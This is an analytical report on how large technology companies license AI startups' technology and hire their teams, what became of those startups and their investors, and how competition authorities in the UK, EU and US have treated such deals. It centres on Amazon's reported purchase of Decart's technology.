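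Amazon's license from Covariant covers RFM-1, a model that lets robots follow commands given as text or images. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, Covariant maintained hundreds of robots at the time, while Amazon had more than 750,000. Amazon could therefore use the model on far more robots than Covariant could, without owning it.

Ownership matters more to a buyer that wants to keep technology away from its competitors, but hiring the team can partly achieve this. If a buyer licenses the compression program from Quillon, the imaginary startup, with the right to modify it, and hires the dozen engineers who wrote it, those engineers can write a second version for the buyer. Quillon may still license the first version to anyone, but it has nobody to repair or improve the program, and other customers will lose interest as it ages.

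Other contract terms can also discourage a startup from using the freedom that a non-exclusive license leaves it, so the word "non-exclusive" in a press release doesn't settle how free the startup is. In a complaint reported by the Washington Post, a whistleblower put Amazon's payment to Covariant at $380 million, plus $20 million later, and alleged that the terms made it unattractive for Covariant to license its technology widely or sell itself. These allegations come from one person.

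Part of the payment in these deals may be for legal protection rather than technology. *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept’s cofounders to bolster AI efforts* (Bensinger, 2024) puts Microsoft's fee to Inflection at roughly $650 million. Other press reports divided it into about $620 million for the license and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. A company that hires most of a startup's staff at once risks claims that they broke their contracts or took trade secrets, and a payment to the startup can remove that risk.

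In its deal with Scale AI, Meta mainly bought nonvoting shares in almost half the company, rather than a license. The shares entitle Meta to nearly half of whatever Scale earns or sells for, but not to a say in electing its directors. The HSR Act counts only shares that carry votes for directors, so a buyer of nonvoting shares normally doesn't have to notify the US agencies, whatever it pays. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, went to Meta to lead its AI work.

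### What became of the startups

The startups that had been building large models mostly stopped. Inflection appointed Sean White as chief executive, gave up competing to build the most capable models, and began selling AI tools to businesses. Character.AI also stopped training its own large models and turned to models that other developers had released. Its app kept many millions of users, though, so the company still had a product that worked without the researchers. In late 2025, after families sued over harm to children, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

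Adept was in a weaker position when Amazon hired most of its team. It had raised over $410 million and was valued at over $1 billion, according to Bensinger, but it was still developing its technology. Adept named a new chief executive and planned to use its existing models to build agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). It has had a low public profile since.

Covariant kept more of its people. Its chief operating officer, Ted Stinson, became chief executive, and one co-founder, Tianhao Zhang, stayed. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* reports that Covariant planned to keep serving customers in industries such as clothing, groceries and pharmaceuticals.

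Scale AI lost business because a competitor of its customers had bought almost half of the company. Google, its largest customer, and OpenAI both pulled back after the deal, since their work with Scale could reveal what they were training their models to do. A month later Scale cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its staff. DOS customers that compete with Amazon in cloud computing could have similar worries, because tuning a model requires looking closely at how its owner built it.

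OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. On 11 July 2025 Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and part of its research team. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, including its product, brand, customers and remaining employees. Within weeks Cognition dismissed 30 of those employees and offered the other 200 or so money to leave.

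Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia with most of the engineers. Groq put its finance chief, Simon Edwards, in charge and kept its cloud service running. In March 2026, Nvidia presented a chip based on Groq's design. Groq can still sell computing on the chips it has, but to design new ones it would have to rebuild its engineering team and compete with Nvidia, which is much larger, employs most of Groq's former engineers and has the right to use its technology.

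Companies whose teams were hired away in earlier deals have generally survived, at least for a while, but their research has suffered most. The ones that did better had an established product and customers who didn't depend on the next breakthrough.

### How investors and staff were paid

In a license deal, the buyer pays the startup, and the startup's shareholders get money only if the startup passes it on. According to press reports in 2024, Inflection's early investors got back 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so returning even 1.1 times that amount would have taken about $1.65 billion, and Microsoft paid $650 million. If the reported returns are right, most of the money must have come from cash or other assets that Inflection still had.

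Adept's investors reportedly got roughly their money back. Character.AI's investors did better, because the company used Google's money to buy them out at a $2.5 billion valuation, two and a half times its valuation the year before. Scale AI distributed Meta's money to its shareholders and to employees who had already earned their shares, and both groups kept a stake in the company.

The Windsurf deal caused the most anger among staff. According to press accounts, about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to investors, who got back around five times the roughly $240 million they had put in. The other half went into pay packages for the about 40 people Google hired, an average of $30 million each, though the two founders reportedly received a large part of it. Employees who had joined in the year before the deal and whom Google didn't hire had not yet earned any shares and at first got nothing.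 Cognition later bought Windsurf, gave all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds, and dropped the waiting period for their shares.

Nvidia and Groq treated staff more evenly five months later. Axios reported that employees who moved would get cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock in place of their unvested ones, at the same $20 billion valuation as investors. Groq would also pay those who stayed. Nvidia may have learned from the Windsurf deal. It also wanted about 90% of Groq's staff, so it had more reason to keep them content than Google had with Windsurf's sales team.

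Prices have also changed relative to the startups' last valuations. Inflection's fee was about a sixth of its last valuation, Adept's about a third and Covariant's about two-thirds, so those three deals look partly like rescues of companies that would have struggled to raise more money. Google paid 2.7 times Character.AI's last valuation and about 1.9 times Windsurf's, and Nvidia paid 2.9 times Groq's. The comparison is rough because some totals include pay for the people who moved. Decart's price, about 1.9 times its May valuation, puts it with this second group, startups that had other choices. Its investors had put in money only six months before, so they would probably not have accepted a deal that merely returned it.

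### Two purchases of whole companies

On 28 September 2026, AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, announced an ordinary purchase of a whole company, World Labs, a San Francisco startup led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a price of $8.2 billion, all in AMD stock, with completion expected by the end of the year if regulators approved. AMD completed the purchase early, and Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

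The two deals have a lot in common. World Labs and AMD had worked together since 2025 to make models run better on AMD's chips, much as Decart had done with Amazon's. Li became AMD's chief scientist. *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Li's co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall were to keep leading the research team with her after the deal closed.

But World Labs builds world models, the part of Decart's business that Amazon is reportedly not buying. Its product Marble turns text, images or video into 3D scenes, and it also works on simulation for training robots, as Oasis does. AMD said that people who build such models can show it what its future chips will need to do. Amazon can get some of that benefit from Decart's researchers without owning Lucy or Oasis. Amazon also has its own model builders, so it may not need Decart's products.

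The $8.2 billion price for World Labs shows that world models can attract a large offer, which might encourage whoever ends up with Lucy and Oasis. But it is a poor guide to what those models would sell for, because AMD also got Li, Johnson, Mildenhall and their team. Without them, World Labs would presumably have been worth a small fraction of that price.

In August 2026 Amazon announced an agreement to acquire DuckLabs, the company behind the DuckDB database, but not the DuckDB project itself. That exclusion makes the deal look at first like a closer match to the Decart purchase. DuckDB's code is open source, meaning that anyone may use, copy and change it, and an independent foundation oversees it.

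PPC Land considers the separation unusual because buyers of such companies usually get the code too. But Amazon wrote that DuckDB would "remain" under the foundation, which suggests that the project was already outside the company. If so, Amazon could buy all of DuckLabs without getting DuckDB, and the deal didn't need to separate them. Decart's models, by contrast, seem to belong to Decart, so the two sides have to separate them deliberately.

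DuckLabs's founders, Hannes Mühleisen and Mark Raasveldt, will work for Amazon and still direct the open-source DuckDB project, so it keeps the people who know it best. If they neglected it, other programmers could copy the code and continue developing it. Customers of Decart's Lucy and Oasis don't have that protection unless Decart has released the models they use.

Three months before the Decart announcement, Amazon wrote that it was acquiring the company DuckLabs. In the 2024 memo about Adept, it wrote that it was "licensing" technology. Its statement on Decart, as Anadolu Ajansı paraphrased it, described a purchase of technology. Amazon's lawyers would have checked each text, so the differences are probably deliberate. This makes an asset purchase more likely than Globes's phrase "acquire Decart" alone would suggest, though a purchase in several steps is still possible.

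### Where Decart fits

If Amazon's description is accurate, the main difference from the license deals is control over DOS. Under non-exclusive licenses, Groq can still license its chip designs to AMD, and Adept could offer its models to Google. Because Decart would have sold DOS rather than licensed it, Amazon could decide whether Google, Nvidia or anyone else has it in future.

The Decart deal also differs from the license deals in requiring regulatory clearance. In the license deals, people could start work for the buyer almost immediately. Google hired Windsurf's founders within days of the OpenAI deal collapsing, and Groq announced its license to Nvidia as a signed agreement, not one awaiting regulatory approval. AMD needed clearance for World Labs, so on this point the Decart deal is closer to an ordinary acquisition.

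The Decart deal looks much more like a license-and-hire deal in its effect on the company left behind. All three founders are leaving, along with the researchers and engineers, a more complete departure than at Covariant or Character.AI. If all the technical staff go, Inflection and Groq are the better comparisons. But both of those companies kept the right to use the technology they had developed, and Decart may not keep that right.

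What happened to the other startups suggests that Lucy and Oasis may struggle as an independent business. Character.AI could replace its own models with other developers' because users came for the characters, but Decart's customers pay for the models' ability to produce live video that responds within milliseconds. A slower version would be much less useful to them. Cognition's purchase of Windsurf is a more hopeful precedent, since a company with its own engineers took over an established product and its users. A similar sale of Lucy would have to happen quickly, while the models were still competitive and some of the people who understood them could help with the handover.

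### Reasons for choosing such a structure

Many commentators assume that buyers use licenses and hiring to avoid merger review. Amazon had a recent reason to want to avoid it. In August 2022 it agreed to buy iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, but it abandoned the deal in January 2024 in the face of European objections and paid iRobot $94 million as a result. Amazon hired Adept's founders five months later. The timing is consistent with an attempt to avoid review, but Amazon could also have learned from the iRobot deal that acquisitions are slow and uncertain, without intending to evade the law.

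Speed is itself a reason to license technology instead of buying the company. The World Labs deal closed in seven weeks, while the iRobot deal was still open after 17 months and never closed. A buyer of an AI startup can tolerate a seven-week wait, but a 17-month wait could ruin the purchase, because engineers get other offers, customers delay decisions and the technology ages. The buyer can do little about these problems because it can't run the target's business before closing. Nobody knows for certain at signing how long the wait will be, and a license removes much of that uncertainty.

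**Unwanted liabilities** are another reason. A license or an asset purchase usually leaves the startup's debts and lawsuits with the seller, but this protection has limits. Google bought no shares in Character.AI in their 2024 deal, but families who sued Character.AI over harm to their children also sued Google, partly because of its close ties to the company and its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle.

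Legal risk could help explain why Amazon would leave out Decart's models. Lucy alters live video of people, so its owner might face claims over faked images or the videos used to train it. Nobody has reported such a claim against Decart, and Amazon runs other services with similar risks. But DOS carries almost none of these risks, so a buyer that mainly wants DOS has little reason to take on Lucy's.

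A buyer may also want only some of the staff. Google took about 40 people from Windsurf, and Amazon took a quarter of Covariant's staff. If either buyer had acquired the whole company, it would have become responsible for every employee and might soon have had to pay for large layoffs. This reason applies less to Decart, which has about 100 people and is losing its researchers and engineers anyway.

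Tax usually gives sellers a reason to prefer a share purchase, but a weaker one when the startup has large past losses. Suppose an American startup has lost $500 million over its life and receives a license fee of $650 million, with no other income or costs that year. US law lets it deduct past losses of up to 80% of a year's profit, or $520 million, so it can use the full $500 million. It pays 21% tax on the remaining $150 million, which is about $32 million, compared with about $137 million without the losses.

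A struggling startup's past losses can reduce the tax on an asset purchase or a license, which leaves more money for its owners. Decart's past losses can't be large enough, relative to the reported price, to reduce the tax much. If the two sides chose an asset purchase, tax is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

**Keeping staff** is often given as an advantage of hiring people directly. The buyer writes each person a new contract and can make most of the money depend on staying, which is harder to do with the share of the price that goes to outside investors. But a buyer of shares can do much the same, as Microsoft did with Hexadite's founders. Amazon's own license deals have had mixed results. David Luan, Adept's former chief executive, left Amazon in early 2026, less than two years after he arrived. Pieter Abbeel, one of Covariant's founders, stayed and in December 2025 took charge of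 research on Amazon's most advanced models, under Peter DeSantis, who also oversees its chips. Decart's founders have reportedly promised to stay for five years, much longer than Luan did, and Amazon may have asked for this because of such departures.

An asset purchase offers most of these advantages too. A non-exclusive license mainly adds speed and a good chance of avoiding notification, but the buyer gives up exclusive control. This makes the suspicion that the license deals were designed to avoid merger review more persuasive than the full list of motives would suggest. It isn't conclusive, because a startup that plans to keep operating needs its technology, and its remaining owners may refuse to sell it.

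Amazon gave up that speed for Decart, although it had used licenses twice before. It can't have been trying to avoid every regulator, because it made the deal depend on regulatory approval. Buying assets instead of shares might still reduce the number of countries where it has to notify regulators, but a wish to avoid Decart's liabilities and unwanted models explains that choice at least as well. Amazon's willingness to wait suggests that it wanted to own DOS. A deal of this size doesn't require ownership, since Nvidia reportedly spent more than twice as much on Groq and accepted a non-exclusive license. But Nvidia was adding a new kind of chip to its range, and few others were likely to use Groq's chips on that scale. DOS already runs on the chips of Amazon's main competitors, so exclusive control is worth more to Amazon than it was to Nvidia.

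## What competition authorities have done about such deals

In 2024, competition authorities in the UK, Germany and the EU examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. All three concluded that a large company can carry out a merger by licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff, but none of them stopped the deal. No competition authority is known to have blocked or reversed a license-and-hire deal since. US agencies have opened several inquiries, but none has led to a public decision.

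### Why the UK authority treated a team as an enterprise

The UK's competition authority, the CMA, opened a formal inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection on 16 July 2024, four months after Microsoft announced it, and cleared the deal on 4 September (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). The CMA gave its reasons in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

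The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise". Part of a business can be enough, but "bare assets" usually aren't. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court explained that a company may be acquiring a business if it takes over a combination of assets already working together, rather than buying equipment and hiring people separately on the open market.

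The CMA asks whether a buyer gets an extra benefit because the assets it acquires were previously used together. For example, a company that recruits twelve programmers from twelve employers to write a compression program has acquired bare assets. If it instead recruits the twelve who wrote another company's compression program, it gets people who know the code, have plans for the next version and are used to working together.

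The CMA assessed several connected agreements Microsoft had made as one transaction. Besides making the job offers and taking the non-exclusive license, Microsoft paid for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a time.

The CMA gave most weight to the team. It saw skilled people as the core of the business because AI models and chatbots soon become obsolete unless such people keep developing them. It decided that hiring Inflection's core team, with its shared know-how, was enough by itself to count as acquiring an enterprise. The license strengthened that conclusion because it let the team use its Inflection work at Microsoft.

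The CMA also found that the team was continuing at least Inflection's consumer AI work inside Microsoft. It removed much of the evidence for this from the published decision, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence was.

Microsoft disputed this reasoning. It argued that Inflection's employees had individually chosen to resign and accept its offers, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It said it had taken the license only so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. It said it had no interest in buying Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot, Copilot.

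The CMA replied that the core of the team had moved, regardless of the form of the individual contracts. Microsoft had also made its offers conditional on the promise not to sue. This weakens the comparison with ordinary recruitment, because an employer who hires someone from a competitor doesn't normally pay the competitor's shareholders first.

Microsoft's argument about ownership is harder to dismiss, because Inflection still owned Pi and its technology and could license them to anyone. The CMA's answer depends on its view that such technology loses its value without the people who develop it. That view is reasonable for AI models but would be less persuasive for a product that changes slowly, such as a patented drug.

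The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's UK sales were too low, so the CMA used the companies' combined share of supply, measured by UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because it thought Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. The combined share was 60% to 70%, far above the 25% threshold, so even a very small addition from Inflection was enough. Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points.

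### Why the UK authority then cleared the deal

The CMA then found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. It compared competition under the deal with the situation before it, when Inflection still had its whole team and was competing.

Pi was about as capable as many other chatbots and stood out for its attention to users' emotions. But it had a very small share of visits, and Inflection had been unable to increase its user numbers much or sustain them. Competitors didn't see Pi's emotional skills as a serious threat, and the CMA thought competitors could copy its features if users came to value them.

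Inflection had also begun offering its models to businesses. None of the potential customers that had considered them named a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. The CMA concluded that losing Inflection as a competitor would make little difference in either market.

These findings are specific to Inflection, so the clearance wouldn't help a buyer much if customers considered the startup it was taking over hard to replace.

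### Germany and the EU

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the deal a de facto takeover because Microsoft had taken on the workforce and gained rights to use Inflection's key technology. The price was high enough for Germany's value-based test, but the authority found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users to give the company substantial operations in the country, and it ended its review in November 2024.

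The German authority had until recently thought it could not deal with direct hiring under merger law, according to *Microsoft/Inflection*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary. But after the review, its president, Andreas Mundt, said the value-based test allows it to examine acquihires and prohibit them if necessary. The authority did not use this power in the Inflection case, so no company has had reason to challenge that view in court there.

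Inflection was too small to meet the EU's own thresholds, so the European Commission got the case through referrals from seven member states. On 3 September 2024, the day before the UK clearance, the EU's highest court limited such referrals in its ruling on the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024) explains that the ruling overturned the Commission's earlier policy. All seven states withdrew their requests, according to the European Commission (2024).

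The Commission therefore took no decision. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that the Commission still considered the agreements a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, because Inflection would turn to a different activity, selling AI services to businesses.

The Commission emphasized how the startup changed, while the CMA had concentrated on what Microsoft gained. They reached the same conclusion about Inflection, but might disagree about a startup like Character.AI, which kept its app and most of its staff when Google hired its founders. A purchase of Decart's technology would more easily count as a merger under both approaches than a non-exclusive license would, because Amazon would own DOS and Decart would presumably have to concentrate on its models.

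The Dutch authority, ACM, was among those that had asked for a review. It had heard concerns that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, leaving consumers and businesses with fewer options. The CMA's findings suggest that these concerns were exaggerated, though the CMA reached those findings only after studying the companies' internal documents. ACM withdrew its request because the deal was below the Dutch thresholds and ACM had no power to examine such deals.

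### US inquiries and their outcomes

According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), US officials have two separate concerns about acquihires. They worry that companies use them to avoid notifying antitrust agencies of an acquisition, and that companies use them to remove young competitors.

| Deal | Agency | Reported action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | FTC | Investigation, June 2024 | None public |
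| Amazon–Adept | FTC | Informal inquiry, July 2024 | None public |
| Amazon–Covariant | FTC | Review of a whistleblower's complaint, early 2025 | None public |
| Google–Character.AI | Justice Department | Investigation, May 2025 | None public |
| Nvidia–Groq | Justice Department | Investigation, reported in September 2026 | None public |

**Amazon and Adept.** On 11 July 2024, three senators told the agencies in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Wyden, that Amazon had in effect acquired Adept while avoiding the required filing. They also saw a conflict of interest in Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which was competing with Adept to build large general-purpose models. Five days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details about the deal.

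Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a later letter that their warning had prompted the inquiry. It may have, but the FTC was already investigating Microsoft's similar deal and might have acted anyway. BusinessWorld's *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept* notes that such informal inquiries don't necessarily lead to an official investigation.

**Amazon and Covariant.** A whistleblower told regulators that Amazon had illegally disguised an acquisition they would have blocked, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), which summarizes a Washington Post report. The $380 million payment was more than three times the notification threshold, then $119.5 million, but the threshold matters only if the Covariant license was exclusive in practice.

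The alleged limits on Covariant's licensing could have had that effect, but the contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether they did. Fabbri reports in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon’s AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws* that the FTC was reviewing the complaint and that Amazon defended the structure as legal.

According to the senators' 2026 letter, the Justice Department was investigating whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid scrutiny and whether it had broken antitrust law.

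The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq soon after the companies announced it in December 2025, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters puts the deal at $17 billion, while Groq investor Alex Davis put it at $20 billion. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* adds that the Groq inquiry became part of a broader investigation of Nvidia during 2026.

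Nvidia says it didn't acquire Groq, which remains a separate business. Barchart reports that the companies did not file the deal for review. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that Groq can remain independent and still be unable to compete as it did before.

The same article reports that Nvidia also paid Poolside, another AI startup, $6 billion for a license and hired 109 of its staff. It argues that repeated deals of this kind are harder to treat as isolated commercial decisions. That is fair, but a company might also repeat the structure because it is quick, without intending to avoid review. Proving intent would probably require internal documents in which Nvidia's executives or lawyers discuss the filing rules.

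According to Reuters, the Justice Department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The fine might be small. At $50,000 a day, the fine for a violation that began when the companies announced the deal on 24 December 2025 would have reached about $13 million by 9 September 2026, less than 0.1% of $17 billion.

In an earlier case with a similar result, Canon agreed in 2016 to pay about $6 billion for Toshiba's medical equipment business, using a shell company so that Toshiba could receive the money before regulators had reviewed the sale. Both companies later paid $2.5 million each to settle US charges that they had evaded the notification rules, and Canon kept the business.

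Fines of this size wouldn't discourage a company that expected to lose the deal if it were reviewed. A lawsuit under section 7 of the Clayton Act would be a greater threat, because a court could order the buyer to give up what it had acquired. To win such a case, the government would have to prove that the deal was an acquisition and that it was likely to harm competition.

### What the FTC has said about acquihires

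In January 2025, the FTC (2025) announced a staff report on the investments that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet had made in AI developers. The staff warned that such partnerships could lock in the dominance of large technology companies. The report covered partnerships in which the startup kept working with its investor, so it is only indirect evidence of how the FTC views acquihires.

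On 15 January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notifying the agency of acquihires, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He said the FTC could examine these deals even when companies hadn't notified it.

Meador also suggested that a company could do a different kind of harm by hiring skilled people it has no productive work for, just to keep them from competitors. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that he compared this to "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". If only 50 engineers in the world can write fast software for a new chip, a company that hires 20 of them and gives them unimportant work leaves its competitors with 30.

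The CMA's reasoning on Inflection would be harder to apply if an employer moved the team it hired to unrelated work, because the CMA relied on evidence that Inflection's team had continued its work at Microsoft. The employer could argue that it had not taken over the old business. Yet the move might harm competition more than letting the team continue, since nobody would benefit from the team's skills.

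The day after Meador's speech, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a television interview that the agency was beginning to examine acquihires. According to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026), he wanted to make sure companies weren't using such deals to get around merger review. WilmerHale reports that he doubted one rule could fit every acquihire but raised the possibility of guidance.

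The FTC chair mentioned acquihires again in March, when the agencies asked for comments on the notification rules (Fortes, 2026, *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires*). The FTC has not publicly brought a case over an acquihire.

### Amazon's abandoned purchase of iRobot

Amazon has been through a long merger review. In August 2022, it agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, and by September the FTC had asked both companies for more information, according to Hadero (2022). Amazon was also waiting for clearance to buy One Medical, a chain of doctors' practices.

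Amazon completed the One Medical purchase in February 2023 without a court challenge from the FTC. The CMA cleared the iRobot deal in June 2023, but the European Commission objected in November because it was concerned that Amazon could make competing robot vacuums harder to find in its online store, or remove them. Lawyers call this **foreclosure**, which means denying rivals something they need or supplying it on worse terms.

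Amazon and iRobot abandoned their deal in January 2024, before the Commission reached a final decision, although *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* describes the Commission as having blocked it. iRobot announced on the same day that it would cut about 31% of its staff. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its main manufacturer took it over.

There is no public evidence that the collapse of the iRobot deal caused Amazon to choose licenses for Adept and Covariant later in 2024. The collapse didn't stop Amazon from buying companies. Amazon has agreed to acquire DuckLabs, and with Decart it has again accepted the kind of risk that ended the iRobot purchase.

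### New rules and proposals

In April 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it assesses mergers and took comments until 26 June, according to its *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) says the draft would tighten the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies while giving more credit for benefits such as scale and innovation. The Brussels Times' *EU drafts stricter merger rules to tackle 'killer acquisitions' and market power* reports that the draft also deals with "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a young competitor to shut it down.

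Weil (2026) expected the final guidelines by the end of the year and thought the Commission would begin following the new approach before then. In October, Financier Worldwide's *New era for merger control* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft.

The guidelines would not have changed the Inflection case, because they explain how the Commission judges a merger it has the power to review. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) notes that the legal test stays the same. Bringing more small startups under review would require lower EU thresholds or more countries with the power to call in deals.

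In Congress, critics of acquihires have mainly written letters. In February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues asked the agencies to examine these deals carefully and to block or reverse any that break antitrust law. In March, Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia's chief executive whether the Groq deal was an attempt to avoid the law (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to*, 2026).

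The senators can draw attention to a deal, but their letters don't change what companies have to report to the agencies. The February letter also mentions a bill on competition in AI and cloud computing, but that bill concerns the Pentagon's contracts and wouldn't extend merger notification to acquihires. The agencies' own review of the notification rules is therefore more likely to change them.

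### The case for tighter rules and the reply

Supporters of tighter rules argue that a deal can harm competition whatever its legal form. A startup may have few customers today but a team that could challenge a large company in a few years. Mundt described acquihires as a way to transfer this competitive potential to the buyer. If the law covers buying a startup but not licensing its technology and hiring its team, companies have a reason to choose the license even when ownership would make more commercial sense.

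Another argument for prior notification is that it would let authorities investigate while the startup still had its team. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal five and a half months after Microsoft announced it. If the CMA had found serious harm, it could have tried to make Microsoft give up the license, but it couldn't have ordered the engineers to return to Inflection.

Microsoft replied, as quoted in The Star, that hiring talent promotes competition and that authorities shouldn't treat it as a merger. People who can change jobs freely get better pay and take their knowledge to employers who can use it. Rules that cover groups of employees could make a large company wary of hiring a fifth engineer from a startup after it has hired four. They could also keep people at a failing company while lawyers argue about whether they form an enterprise.

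However, hiring can reduce competition for workers. Wolters Kluwer's commentary cites research by Bar-Isaac and colleagues on acquihires and monopsony, the power of an employer that faces little competition for staff. If one of two companies that need a rare skill absorbs the other's team, the engineers may earn a large bonus now but have no other employer to move to later. Whether tighter rules would help or hurt workers therefore depends on how many other employers want to hire them.

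Investors have a different objection. Many startups never become profitable or go public, so a deal with a large company may be investors' only way to recover their money.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten startups. One stake grows to $60 million, four startups make deals with large companies that return $12 million each to the fund, and five fail. The fund gets back $108 million. If stricter rules cause buyers to drop two of the four deals and those startups also fail, the fund gets back $84 million and loses $16 million. Investors would then have less reason to fund new startups, including those that might compete with the large companies.

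The size of this effect is uncertain. AMD bought World Labs through an ordinary acquisition and closed it in seven weeks, so a review doesn't necessarily prevent investors from selling. The iRobot case suggests a larger effect, since the company went bankrupt less than two years after its sale to Amazon fell through. But cheaper competitors had already been taking iRobot's customers, and Amazon might not have been able to save it.

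The objections are stronger against blocking deals than against requiring companies to report them. A notification rule could exempt ordinary job moves and apply only when the buyer also pays the startup and hires most of its technical staff. Companies would still face paperwork and a wait of at least 30 days, during which employees might leave for other jobs. ICLE, a research center that favors lighter notification rules, asked the agencies in 2023 to scale back their proposals. A month's wait could matter to a small startup running out of money, but it is a modest burden on a deal worth billions of dollars, and it would give authorities a chance to act before the team has moved.

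## The competition questions the Decart deal raises

A competition authority reviewing Amazon's deal with Decart would probably focus on its vertical effects, which come from combining companies at different stages of the same supply chain. Decart's DOS software helps customers run AI models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The deal would give Amazon, which sells computing time on its own chips, control of a tool that customers of competing chips use. Amazon and Decart compete directly only in software for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which Amazon already offers its own compiler.

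The main vertical concern is foreclosure, which was also the European Commission's objection to Amazon's purchase of iRobot. According to PYMNTS's *Incentives to Foreclose*, the Commission asks whether the merged company would be able to shut out rivals, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether competition would suffer. An objection fails if any answer is no. UK and US authorities ask similar questions.

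### Why the Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

The closest precedent is Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, another Israeli startup. Run:ai's software assigns AI jobs to a company's chips so that fewer chips sit idle, while DOS makes each model run faster on a given chip. A chipmaker that owned either product could favor its own hardware.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai fell below the EU's merger thresholds because Run:ai had negligible revenue. EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, a reprint of the Commission's press release, explains how the Commission came to review the deal anyway. Italy's competition authority used its power to call in smaller deals and on 30 September 2024 asked the Commission to take over. The Commission agreed a month later. Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November, and the Commission approved it without conditions on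 20 December, at the end of its initial 25-working-day review.

The Commission considered whether Nvidia might abuse the purchase by making its GPUs work badly with software from Run:ai's competitors, which would push GPU owners towards Run:ai. It also considered whether Nvidia might make Run:ai's software work badly with other companies' chips, so that Run:ai's customers would have a reason to choose Nvidia's. The Commission asked Nvidia's customers whether they got discounts for buying software and GPUs together, according to PYMNTS's *EU Probes Nvidia Over Alleged Bundling Practices Amid Run:ai Acquisition Scrutiny*.

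The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-center GPUs. But it concluded that Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive to shut out competing software, because customers widely used tools that kept such software compatible with Nvidia's GPUs. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. The Commission rejected the second concern because Run:ai didn't have a significant position in its market, and customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own.

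Some civil society groups had wanted a longer investigation. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organization, argued that Run:ai's software could make Nvidia's already leading GPUs perform better. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* listed Amazon and Google among the chipmakers that might lose access to the software.

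The comparison with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai two years earlier mostly helps Amazon. If the Commission let the dominant chipmaker buy such software, a much smaller chipmaker should have an easier case. However, the clearance depended partly on Run:ai's weak market position, and an authority would have to establish Decart's position separately. Amazon is reportedly paying more than ten times what Nvidia paid. The higher price may reflect the value of Decart's team, or DOS may be much harder to replace than Run:ai's software was. Amazon's internal documents would probably show which.

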